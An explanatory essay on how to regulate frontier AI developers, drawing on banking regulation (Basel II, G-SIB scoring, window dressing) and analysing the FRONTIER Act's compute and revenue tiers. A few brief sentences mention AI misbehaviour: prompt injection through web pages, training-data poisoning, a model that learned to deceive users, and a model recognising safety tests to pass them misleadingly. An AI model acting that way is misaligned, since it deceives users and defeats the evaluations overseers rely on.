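# Rules, market discipline or approval: choosing how to regulate frontier AI developers

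## The choice a regulator faces, and why banks are the usual comparison

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Few firms can afford the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Customers use the models to write software, answer questions and run parts of other products. The same general abilities could help an attacker design a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. A legislature that wants to limit such severe harms and keep the benefits has to decide what to require, who checks it, and when an official may step in.

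One option is to let the firms police themselves, and the US federal government had largely chosen it by the fall of 2026. After a roundtable with President Trump in late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards, because voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose six principal authors included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already called self-regulation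 an important first step but judged it unlikely to give enough protection.

### Five instruments

A legislated rule is a requirement that a statute or regulation sets in advance and applies equally to every firm it covers. The standard example in banking is the minimum capital ratio, which requires a bank to fund a set share of its risky assets with its shareholders' money. In AI, California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

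Market discipline is the pressure that investors, lenders, insurers, customers and courts awarding damages put on a firm to limit risk. A bank whose loans look likely to default pays more to borrow, because its bondholders would lose money if it failed. An AI developer would face similar pressure if a hospital read two developers' published risk assessments and signed with the more careful one. In both cases, the outsider needs information about the firm's risks and must have something to lose if the firm is careless.

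Under an approval regime, such as the one for medicines, a firm may not release a product until an authority has reviewed evidence and agreed. Banks launch most of their products without such permission, but they need their supervisor's consent before using their own risk models to calculate capital requirements. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues listed government licensing of a model's deployment among the options. Federal policy has gone the other way. An executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity set up voluntary government access to certain models before release. The White House cut the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Under a clause quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental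 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In the same month, however, the administration forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access by applying export controls to them, a step that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls unprecedented. A government without an approval regime can evidently still stop a model, but it does so with a power created for another purpose, and developers have less idea beforehand of what evidence would satisfy it.

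A license, such as a bank charter, permits a firm to carry on an activity, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions or withdraw it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sketches an equivalent for AI. A statute would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to oversight, and officials could revoke a license in extreme cases. Unlike approval, which applies to a model, a license applies to the company, so it can cover what the company does between releases, including how it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally.

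Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over what to do with it. Wills writes that bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills would give AI supervisors similar access, including to internal meetings. They would begin with informal guidance and could later delay a deployment. The state laws on frontier AI rely much more on documents developers write themselves.

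These instruments overlap in practice. A license usually brings supervision, and supervisors spend part of their time enforcing rules. Distinguishing them is still useful because each depends on a different person having the right information at the right time.

### Three problems that any choice has to meet

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Most of the harms at issue here are externalities. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, defined critical harms as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Few of the victims would be the developer's shareholders or customers.

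A well-informed, law-abiding firm may still take too little care, as some invented figures show. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion of damage by one in a thousand. The expected benefit to society is $100 million, so the measure is worth its cost. But if the developer has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected benefit is $20 million, and it has no financial reason to adopt the measure. In general, if a measure costs *c* and reduces the probability of a harm *H* by *p*, society gains when *pH* exceeds *c*, but a firm that can lose at most *A* gains only when *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A* exceeds *c*. Even this assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for the full damage, which is far from certain when a stranger has misused the model.

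The gap between *H* and *A* also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Deposit insurance is the classic cause in banking, because savers who know the state will repay them have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money.

Information asymmetry means that one party knows more than the other. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, what went wrong in testing and how its own staff use the models. The regulator knows only what the developer tells it, unless the law gives it another way to find out. This is the gap supervision addresses most directly. As an example, Wills points to capability gains that a company has seen internally but not made public.

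Part of the difficulty with AI, though, is that the developer may not know what its model can do any more than the regulator does. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Access to a company's files lets the regulator learn what the developer knows, but it does little to reveal capabilities that neither has noticed. Someone has to run tests to find those, and has to know which tests to run.

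Conditions also change after the decision. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning and to extra computing while answering, whereas the bill had measured computing used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the episode to argue that rules defining which models are covered quickly become outdated. A finding about a single model can also become outdated, because developers and users discover new ways to extend a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat the risk assessment when that happens.

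A legislature has to understand a risk before it writes a rule, and an approval authority has to understand it on the day of release. Market discipline requires investors and customers to understand it too, and to stand to lose if they are wrong. Supervisors can start with less knowledge and learn as they go, which is the main argument for them in a young industry. But supervision relies on officials' discretion, and Wills concedes that they may use it arbitrarily or grow too deferential to firms that pay far better than the government does.

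### Why finance, and what Basel II put together

Wills lists aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as other fields where officials supervise firms that know more than they do. Finance remains the usual comparison because a bank's risk is spread across its whole business, in thousands of positions that change daily and that an outsider cannot easily value, whereas a drug regulator can study a fixed compound. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law often regulates the company rather than the product in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly, and they want frontier AI law to do the same. Some of the risks they have in mind, such as an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system, could not be found by inspecting a finished model.

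Banks and frontier AI developers are also alike in their size and in how far trouble at one firm can spread. A handful of banks dominate most national markets, and trouble at one can reach the rest because banks lend to one another and frightened depositors do not always distinguish a sound bank from a weak one. AI developers do not hold each other's debts, but many products, possibly including safety-critical ones, can use the same model, and a flaw in it would appear in all of them at once.

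Bank regulators have long used several instruments at once, and the clearest statement of that approach is Basel II. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published this accord in 2004. The Committee cannot make law, so its members write the standards into their own national rules. The accord has three parts, called pillars.

Pillar 1 is a capital requirement. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. The bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, adds up the results, and must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of the total. Under the accord's standard weights, $100 million of loans to companies without a credit rating counts in full and requires $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counts at 35 percent and requires $2.8 million.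 Banks must also hold capital against trading losses and operational failures such as fraud.

Pillar 2 is supervisory review. The bank assesses how much capital its risks require, including risks the formula misses, such as lending too much to one industry. Supervisors examine that assessment and can demand more capital than the minimum.

Pillar 3 is market discipline through disclosure. A bank publishes details of its capital and risks so that those who lend to it or trade with it can judge how risky it is and charge accordingly.

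Each pillar makes up for a weakness in another. Supervisors can fill the gaps that a formula leaves, and investors who read the published figures may notice when supervisors are mistaken or lenient. Pillar 1 makes those figures useful by giving every bank the same unit of account. None of this proves that the combination works. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 broke out while countries were still putting the accord into effect, and it showed that a bank could report ample capital shortly before it needed rescue. The Committee responded with Basel III, which raised the capital requirements and kept the three pillars.

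American law on frontier AI so far most resembles Pillar 3, because developers publish safety frameworks and reports, and outsiders may react to them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, would add something closer to Pillar 2, with private verification organizations doing much of the checking. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The first large difference between AI and banking explains why nobody has proposed a credible Pillar 1.

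Banks have standard measures of risk. These are imperfect, and banks have gamed them, but a bank, its supervisor and its investors can all compute the same ratio and argue about the result. There is no equivalent measure for AI developers, so a regulator could not yet check whether a developer was keeping its risk below a fixed level. Under most AI laws, training compute determines which developers are covered, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research finding singles out models above the usual threshold as especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

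The other large difference is the public safety net. Governments insure deposits, and central banks lend to solvent banks in a panic. That protection creates moral hazard, which gives the state a reason to supervise banks. It also gives the state leverage, because banks accept scrutiny in return for protection they badly want. AI developers receive no comparable guarantee, so the case for overseeing them has to rest on harm to outsiders, and the authority to do so has to come from a prohibition or a license instead of an exchange. Capital is also less useful after an AI failure than after a bank's, because it can cover a bad loan but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

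### Where the law stood in early December 2026

California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and California's had been in force since January, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act had placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier duties for the most capable models. US federal arrangements were voluntary and rested on the June executive order and the September commitment. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by the time of CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). Congress had competing proposals but no statute. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill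 to make reporting and monitoring mandatory, which Hawley was still urging in June, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). On November 19 three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with civil penalties, emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and freedom for states to go further, but they had not yet released the bill's text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again under the incoming Democratic majority reported in Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

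## Judging the firm: complexity, systemic importance and speed of change

The sponsors of any AI bill in the next Congress will have to decide which developers it should cover and how closely officials should watch them. Both decisions are easier after describing each firm's complexity, systemic importance and speed of change. Complexity is how hard it is for an outsider to tell what risks the firm is running. Systemic importance is how much its failure or misconduct would harm many others. Speed of change is how quickly its products, methods and risks change relative to the time a regulator needs to respond.

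### What each property counts against

A bank is complex when outsiders cannot easily value what it owns. One sign is a large holding of Level 3 assets, which trade too rarely to have a reliable market price, so the bank values them with its own models. Another is a large volume of over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are contracts the bank negotiates privately with each counterparty. AI developers publish no comparable standard figures, but a regulator could ask how much of the evidence about a model's risks is public, whether independent testers agree with the developer, and how many models work together in one product. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and that the two together could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

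Complexity most weakens the case for market discipline, because market discipline needs outsiders who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. It also weakens the case for approval when the authority examines one model at a time, because the evidence on each model might look reassuring.

Systemic importance is a reason not to rely on investors, customers and courts to discipline a firm, even when they are well informed, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook, adds that investors who expect a government rescue put less pressure on a bank to be careful. Systemic importance also weakens licensing, because a threat to revoke the license of a company that hospitals and banks depend on may not be credible. Carrying out the threat would cause much of the harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

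One way to measure speed of change is to divide the time a regulator needs to respond by the time between major changes at the firm. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after they published it. Over those two and a half years, the developer could release five new models. A high ratio counts against detailed legislated rules and against any approval process that ends at release. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A deployed AI model can also become dangerous quickly, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

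The three properties do not always go together. A water company is systemically important, but its technology is familiar and changes slowly, so fixed rules and inspections can work well. A small trading firm may be complex and change quickly, but market discipline may be enough if the firm can ruin only its own investors. The largest frontier developers seem to rank high on all three properties, which favors supervision. How strong that case is depends on what systemic importance means for an AI company. Finance has the most developed way of measuring systemic importance.

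### How bank regulators score systemic importance

Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has published a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). It uses the Basel Committee's scoring method, which measures how much damage a bank's failure would do but not how likely the bank is to fail, so a very safe bank can have a high score.

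Five categories count for 20 percent each:

- Size is the bank's total exposures, roughly everything on which it could lose money.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity covers its claims and liabilities outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness covers what it lends to and borrows from other financial institutions, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere, such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.
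- Complexity covers derivatives, Level 3 assets and securities that the bank may sell, and stands for how slow and costly it would be to wind the bank up.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the total therefore gets 300 points. The overall score is the weighted average:

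score = Σ *wᵢ* × 10,000 × (*xᵢ* / *Xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the bank's amount for indicator *i*, *Xᵢ* is the sample total and *wᵢ* is the indicator's weight. The table shows how an invented bank scores against the end-2024 totals on the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, which has the data behind the method.

| Indicator | Weight | Invented bank (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Points |
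|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | 2,300 | 112,282 | 204.8 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | 600 | 26,525 | 226.2 |
| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% | 450 | 21,778 | 206.6 |
| Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 225 | 11,305 | 199.0 |
| Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 250 | 11,117 | 224.9 |
| Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 400 | 20,204 | 198.0 |
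| Assets under custody | 6.67% | 3,000 | 227,864 | 131.7 |
| Payments | 6.67% | 70,000 | 3,448,906 | 203.0 |
| Underwriting | 3.33% | 200 | 9,105 | 219.7 |
| Trading volume | 3.33% | 2% of the total | – | 200.0 |
| OTC derivatives (face value) | 6.67% | 32,000 | 715,872 | 447.0 |
| Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 20 | 756 | 264.6 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 150 | 4,445 | 337.5 |

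The category scores are 204.8 for size, 216.4 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 207.3 for interconnectedness, 181.5 for substitutability and 349.7 for complexity. They average 231.9, which rounds to 232.

A bank with 130 points or more joins the list and has to hold extra capital. The amount depends on its bucket, a band 100 points wide. The first bucket adds 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, the second 1.5, the third 2, the fourth 2.5 and the fifth 3.5. The invented bank falls in the second bucket, which starts at 230. The November 2026 list has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and none in the fifth, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经.

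The method involves a good deal of judgment, even though the arithmetic looks objective. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting the scores of payment and custody banks more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. An earlier version of *Global systemically important banks* includes a hypothetical bank that holds a fifth of the sample's custody assets. The bank scores 283 with the cap and would score 350 without it, enough for the next bucket. Supervisors may also add a bank that scores below the cutoff, though the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

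Each indicator is a share of the industry's total, so the threshold rises in absolute terms as the industry grows. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, and the 130-point threshold still means 1.3 percent of measured activity. If an AI law instead fixes its threshold in dollars or computing operations, it will cover more firms as the industry expands, unless somebody updates it.

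### The American asset thresholds

American law also sorts banks by a cruder measure, their total assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards, including stress tests and liquidity rules, to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. Smaller regional banks complained that the law treated them like Wall Street firms. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The new law exempted banks below $100 billion from the stricter standards and let the Federal Reserve decide which of them to apply to banks in between. The following year the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories based on assets and other measures, such as cross-border activity and reliance on short-term wholesale funding.

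Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it below the threshold at which stricter rules applied automatically. On the Basel scale, a bank with €200 billion of exposures gets about 18 points for size. When the bank's depositors ran in March 2023, the government protected all of them, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs at other banks. The failure shows that a firm can be too small to meet the official definition of systemic and still alarm the government enough to prompt a rescue. It does not prove that the old threshold would have saved the bank, since the 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to be stricter with a bank of that size.

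### How firms behave near a line

Because the Basel score uses year-end figures, the invented bank has a strong reason to shrink briefly at the end of the year, a practice regulators call window dressing. If it cuts its derivatives by an eighth, or €4 trillion, before December 31, its score falls from 232 to 228 and its surcharge from 1.5 to 1 percent. With €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it then needs €4 billion less capital, and it can rebuild the position in January.

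Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether real banks do this, using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions. Before the surcharges began to apply in 2016, banks just below a bucket line behaved much like the others at year-end. Afterwards, they cut their derivatives significantly more. The economists attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end drop, around half the total, to the G-SIB framework. That is 3 to 5 percent of global activity, according to their shorter account, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*. They were less sure about repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. They also cite an estimate by Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik that year-end reductions between 2014 and 2020 lowered the requirements of up to 13 banks and kept three of them off the list altogether.

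The banks dispute some of this. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window dressing by the Forum's members, the US G-SIBs. The Forum has an interest in that answer, but the result may still be compatible with the international one. Few American banks are close to a bucket threshold in any year, so a national sample could easily miss an effect concentrated there. The Basel Committee (2024) took the problem seriously enough to propose using averages over the whole year, which would remove most of the benefit of a cut lasting a few days.

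Lawmakers should expect the same behavior from AI developers wherever a small change in a reported number brings a large change in duties. A figure that covers a long period is harder to manipulate than one taken on a single date, and developers gain less from manipulating it if duties increase in small steps rather than one large one.

### Three things that "systemic" can mean

Bank regulators worry most about contagion, in which one bank's trouble spreads to others through loans and frightened depositors. Contagion is weak among AI developers, because if one went bankrupt, its rivals would probably gain customers.

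AI developers resemble banks more closely in how much customers depend on one provider. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies, with billions of dollars of commerce passing through it each day. An attacker who hid instructions in web pages that the system reads, or planted malicious text in its training data, could make many products malfunction at once, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. The closest Basel category is substitutability. A comparable measure for AI would count the critical services that rely on a provider and estimate how long they would need to switch.

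The third meaning is direct harm caused by a model, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" largely in this sense. It applies the label to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Direct harm has no close counterpart in banking, where the damage from a bank's failure grows with the bank's business. Market share is a poor guide to this risk because a model with few users could do great harm if one of them were malicious or if somebody stole the model.

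A regulator needs to be able to keep the service running if the danger is dependence, much as bank authorities keep payments flowing while they close a failed bank, but to stop the model quickly if the danger is direct harm. These needs can conflict, which a single score of systemic importance would hide. An order to stop a dangerous model may suddenly cut off customers who depend on it, so a law aimed at both dangers needs a plan for those customers.

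### Covering companies, models or uses

A law can regulate particular AI models, particular uses of AI, or the companies that develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating the companies, largely because of the problems they identify with the other two approaches.

Their example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the ad. Such a law burdens many harmless users and misses some of the gravest risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users are poorly placed to notice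 and may themselves be deceived.

A law that regulates individual models is hard to apply because developers build new systems by adjusting and combining old ones. A duty to report each "new model" could lead to disputes about what counts as new. Such a law would also fail to cover hazards outside the models, such as the theft of a valuable training method. Covering only models with proven dangerous capabilities would not help, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities, at a time when the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these models.

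Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions in between, whatever it called the resulting product. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to do so in the current one. They expect this kind of threshold to need less frequent revision because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

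One of the two objections they consider is that a developer might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none reached the threshold. They reply, persuasively, that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that such a maneuver would be easy to notice in an industry with so few firms.

Dangerous capabilities may also spread to developers who spend far less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to how to regulate those developers. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and they maintain that the leading companies would still need their own regime because the newest risks are likely to appear there first. That justifies regulating large companies, though not regulating them alone. The possible spread of capabilities also weakens their claim that a spending threshold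 ages slowly. If a given level of capability becomes cheaper each year, more developers will be able to reach it without crossing the threshold.

### Compute as a coverage threshold

Most existing laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as their measure. In 2023 two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security, held workshops on how to define frontier AI. In their summary for CSET, Toner and Fist write that the measure is appealing because more training compute usually means more capability for a given type of model, and because compute is fairly easy to define and verify. They add that it spares small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

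Toner and Fist nevertheless doubt that compute can serve as the only test in the long term. New methods may need less of it, and strict duties above a line would encourage developers to count it creatively. They compare this with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to break large payments into smaller ones. They suggest supplementing compute with performance on standard tests, the cost of development, or how much society relies on a model. They also distinguish two meanings of "frontier". It can mean the most advanced models at any moment, a group that keeps changing, or every model above a fixed level of risk, which in time will include many that are far from new.

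Training compute is already difficult to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that failed halfway. Developers once spent about 99 percent of training compute on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to rise. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules built around large pretraining runs would lose their effectiveness if progress came from elsewhere, as much of it did with o1. The warning applies even if pretraining still works, provided other methods also produce dangerous capabilities.

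*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The paper also shows that the choice between "or" and "and" can change which models a law covers. In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered a model that exceeded 10²⁶ operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that did, which would have included efficient models trained with less compute. The final version covered a model that exceeded 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

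Any fixed compute threshold will eventually cover far more models than it does today. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, but only a handful were thought to have passed the 10²⁶ threshold used by California and New York. It cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that 357 models will exceed the lower threshold by 2030 and 239 will exceed the higher one. One company may train dozens of these models, so a regulator would have a smaller and steadier workload if it oversaw companies rather than examining each model.

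### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and money to decide how much that developer must do. This resembles a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a possible step toward purely company-based coverage.

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it partly accounts for the shift of compute beyond pretraining. The definition does not mention the compute used to generate training data or to run the finished model.

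Under the bill, a frontier developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to fall into either category. The figures include affiliates and are recalculated on the first day of every month. A three-year total is much harder to manipulate than a bank's year-end balance.

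Three invented developers show how this works.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an independent laboratory | 4 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Birch, a company selling one AI model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $900 million | $4 billion | Large |
| Cedar, a laboratory counted with its parent group | 5 × 10²⁶ | $200 billion | $11 billion | Very large |

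Birch passes both tests for the large tier and neither test for the tier above. Cedar may earn almost nothing itself, but its parent's sales put it in the top tier. The bill, though, defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and a few more words would remove the doubt.

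Alder is the troubling case because it spends more than Cedar and has trained a model of similar scale, yet having hardly any customers puts it in the lowest tier. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below, as the Office of Rep. Trahan explains, so Alder would avoid both the annual audit required of large developers and the independent verification required of very large ones. Even with $4.9 billion in revenue, it would not need a verifier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover Alder on spending alone.

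A revenue test is defensible if the concern is dependence, since revenue roughly reflects how much customers rely on a developer. It is hard to defend if the concern is direct harm, and the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A laboratory without customers could still lose control of its model or have it stolen. The revenue test also does little to protect struggling start-ups, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the top tier too broad, since a retailer with $5 billion in sales would join it after training one qualifying model on a modest budget. Making the spending test sufficient by itself would cover Alder but not the retailer.

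Similarly, the bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but not lower them. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. If an American developer used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as dangerous as those above the bill's compute threshold, and had never trained a larger one, only Congress could bring the developer within the Act.

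## Legislated rules: when they work and how they go out of date

Leaving the thresholds to Congress has a drawback, as that example shows, but it also protects developers. A company that stays below a statutory threshold knows that officials can't extend the rules to cover it on their own.

California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident shows other advantages of a fixed rule. Developers know the deadline in advance, so they can set up a procedure before anything goes wrong. The deadline is the same for every developer, regardless of its relationship with the governor. To prove a violation, the state has to establish when the company discovered the incident and when it reported it, which is much easier than arguing about whether the company behaved responsibly. Officials also have little discretion, so a regulator that has grown too friendly with a firm is less able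 to excuse it.

The drawback is that rules fit some cases poorly. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour penalizes a careful driver doing 75 on an empty road and does nothing about a drunk one doing 65. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Even the 15-day rule leaves some discretion, because somebody has to interpret the phrase "critical safety incident".

### The cost of deciding early

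Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between the two as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a regulator or court works out afterwards what a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, requires in the case at hand. Writers on AI policy usually call a standard a principle. A rule costs more to write because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but a standard costs more to apply because firms must pay for advice on what it probably means and officials must investigate each case afresh.

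Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* and *s*. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of applications, *n*, is large enough that

*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*

Suppose lawmakers want to require developers to test new models before release. A detailed rule costs $20 million to research and write, and a one-line standard costs $1 million. Each application costs the developer and the regulator a combined $100,000 under the rule and $500,000 under the standard. The rule saves $400,000 each time, so it recovers its extra $19 million at the 48th application. If eight developers each release three models a year, that takes two years. A rule that lasts five years covers 120 releases and saves a net $29 million. If lawmakers have to replace it after 18 months, it covers only 36 releases and loses $4.6 million.

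Detailed rules are therefore an awkward fit for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of firms to spread the cost of a rule over, and the rule may not last long enough to make up for that. Bank regulators in the United States can spread the cost over more than four thousand banks. This comparison of costs also doesn't include harm. If a rule requires the wrong tests, cheap enforcement only ensures that every firm runs them. However, firms are more likely to obey a law they can understand cheaply, which favors detailed rules even where they cost more to write.

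A small industry also creates a problem for standards. If officials judge reasonable care partly by what developers already do or can afford, a large developer can lower future expectations by taking less care now. A rule removes this incentive once it exists, though the same developer may have lobbied over its wording.

Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers set a rule's content from how complex the rule is. They can set either a simple rule or a very detailed one in advance. Both will go out of date, but the detailed one takes longer to revise.

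### Requiring a technique, a result or a process

Lawmakers who want a rule still have to decide what it should control. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules that require a particular technology, a particular result, or a planning process.

A technology requirement works best when the regulated firms are similar and the regulator knows what works. In AI, it might require developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. For several years developers relied heavily on this method to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024, research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out. A law that required the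 older method would have given developers less reason to work on the newer one.

A performance requirement sets a result, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. For AI, a regulator could require a model to withstand a set share of attempts to get around its safeguards. This is attractive when firms differ, since each can find its own cheapest method, but Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, in *Performance-Based Regulation*, stress that it depends on the government's ability to specify and measure performance. New Zealand ran into this problem when its building reforms of the early 1990s replaced many prescriptions with performance goals. Thousands of homes then let in water and rotted, often years after an inspector had approved them. Measurement can also fail because the firm controls the thing being measured. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that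 recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted. An AI model that recognizes a safety test could produce a similarly misleading result, even if nobody at the company intended it.

A management requirement makes a firm study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies where contamination could enter, sets limits at those points, monitors them and keeps records. Coglianese and Lazer, who also studied industrial safety and environmental protection, recommend this approach where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all.

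Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, because regulators cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened. The condition about differences between firms holds less well, since the leading developers build broadly similar systems with similar hardware. That leaves room for some technology requirements, particularly in security. At their 2023 workshops, Toner and Fist found that protection against model theft was the closest to ready of the requirements that went beyond reporting, because existing cybersecurity standards covered much of it. They thought it premature to prescribe tests for dangerous capabilities, because experts had not agreed on which tests to use.

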